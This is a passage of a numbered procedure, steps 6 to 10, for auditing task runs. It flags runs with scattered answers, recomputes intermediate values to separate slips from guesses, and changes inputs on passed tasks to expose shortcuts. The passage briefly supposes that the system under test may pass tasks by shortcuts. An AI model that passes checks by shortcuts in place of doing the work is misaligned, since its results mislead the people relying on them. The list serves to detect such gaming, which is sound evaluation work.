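6. Flag tasks above the threshold, and start with those whose answers scatter most.
7. Recompute the intermediate values of flagged runs to separate slips from guesses. If a step is unclear, rewrite it and rerun.
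8. Audit a random sample of about 50 tasks that passed, by reading the log or changing the input so that the procedure's answer must change.
9. If the audit finds shortcuts, run the changed-input check on all the tasks that passed.
10. For long procedures, split the work into steps and compare or vote on each one.
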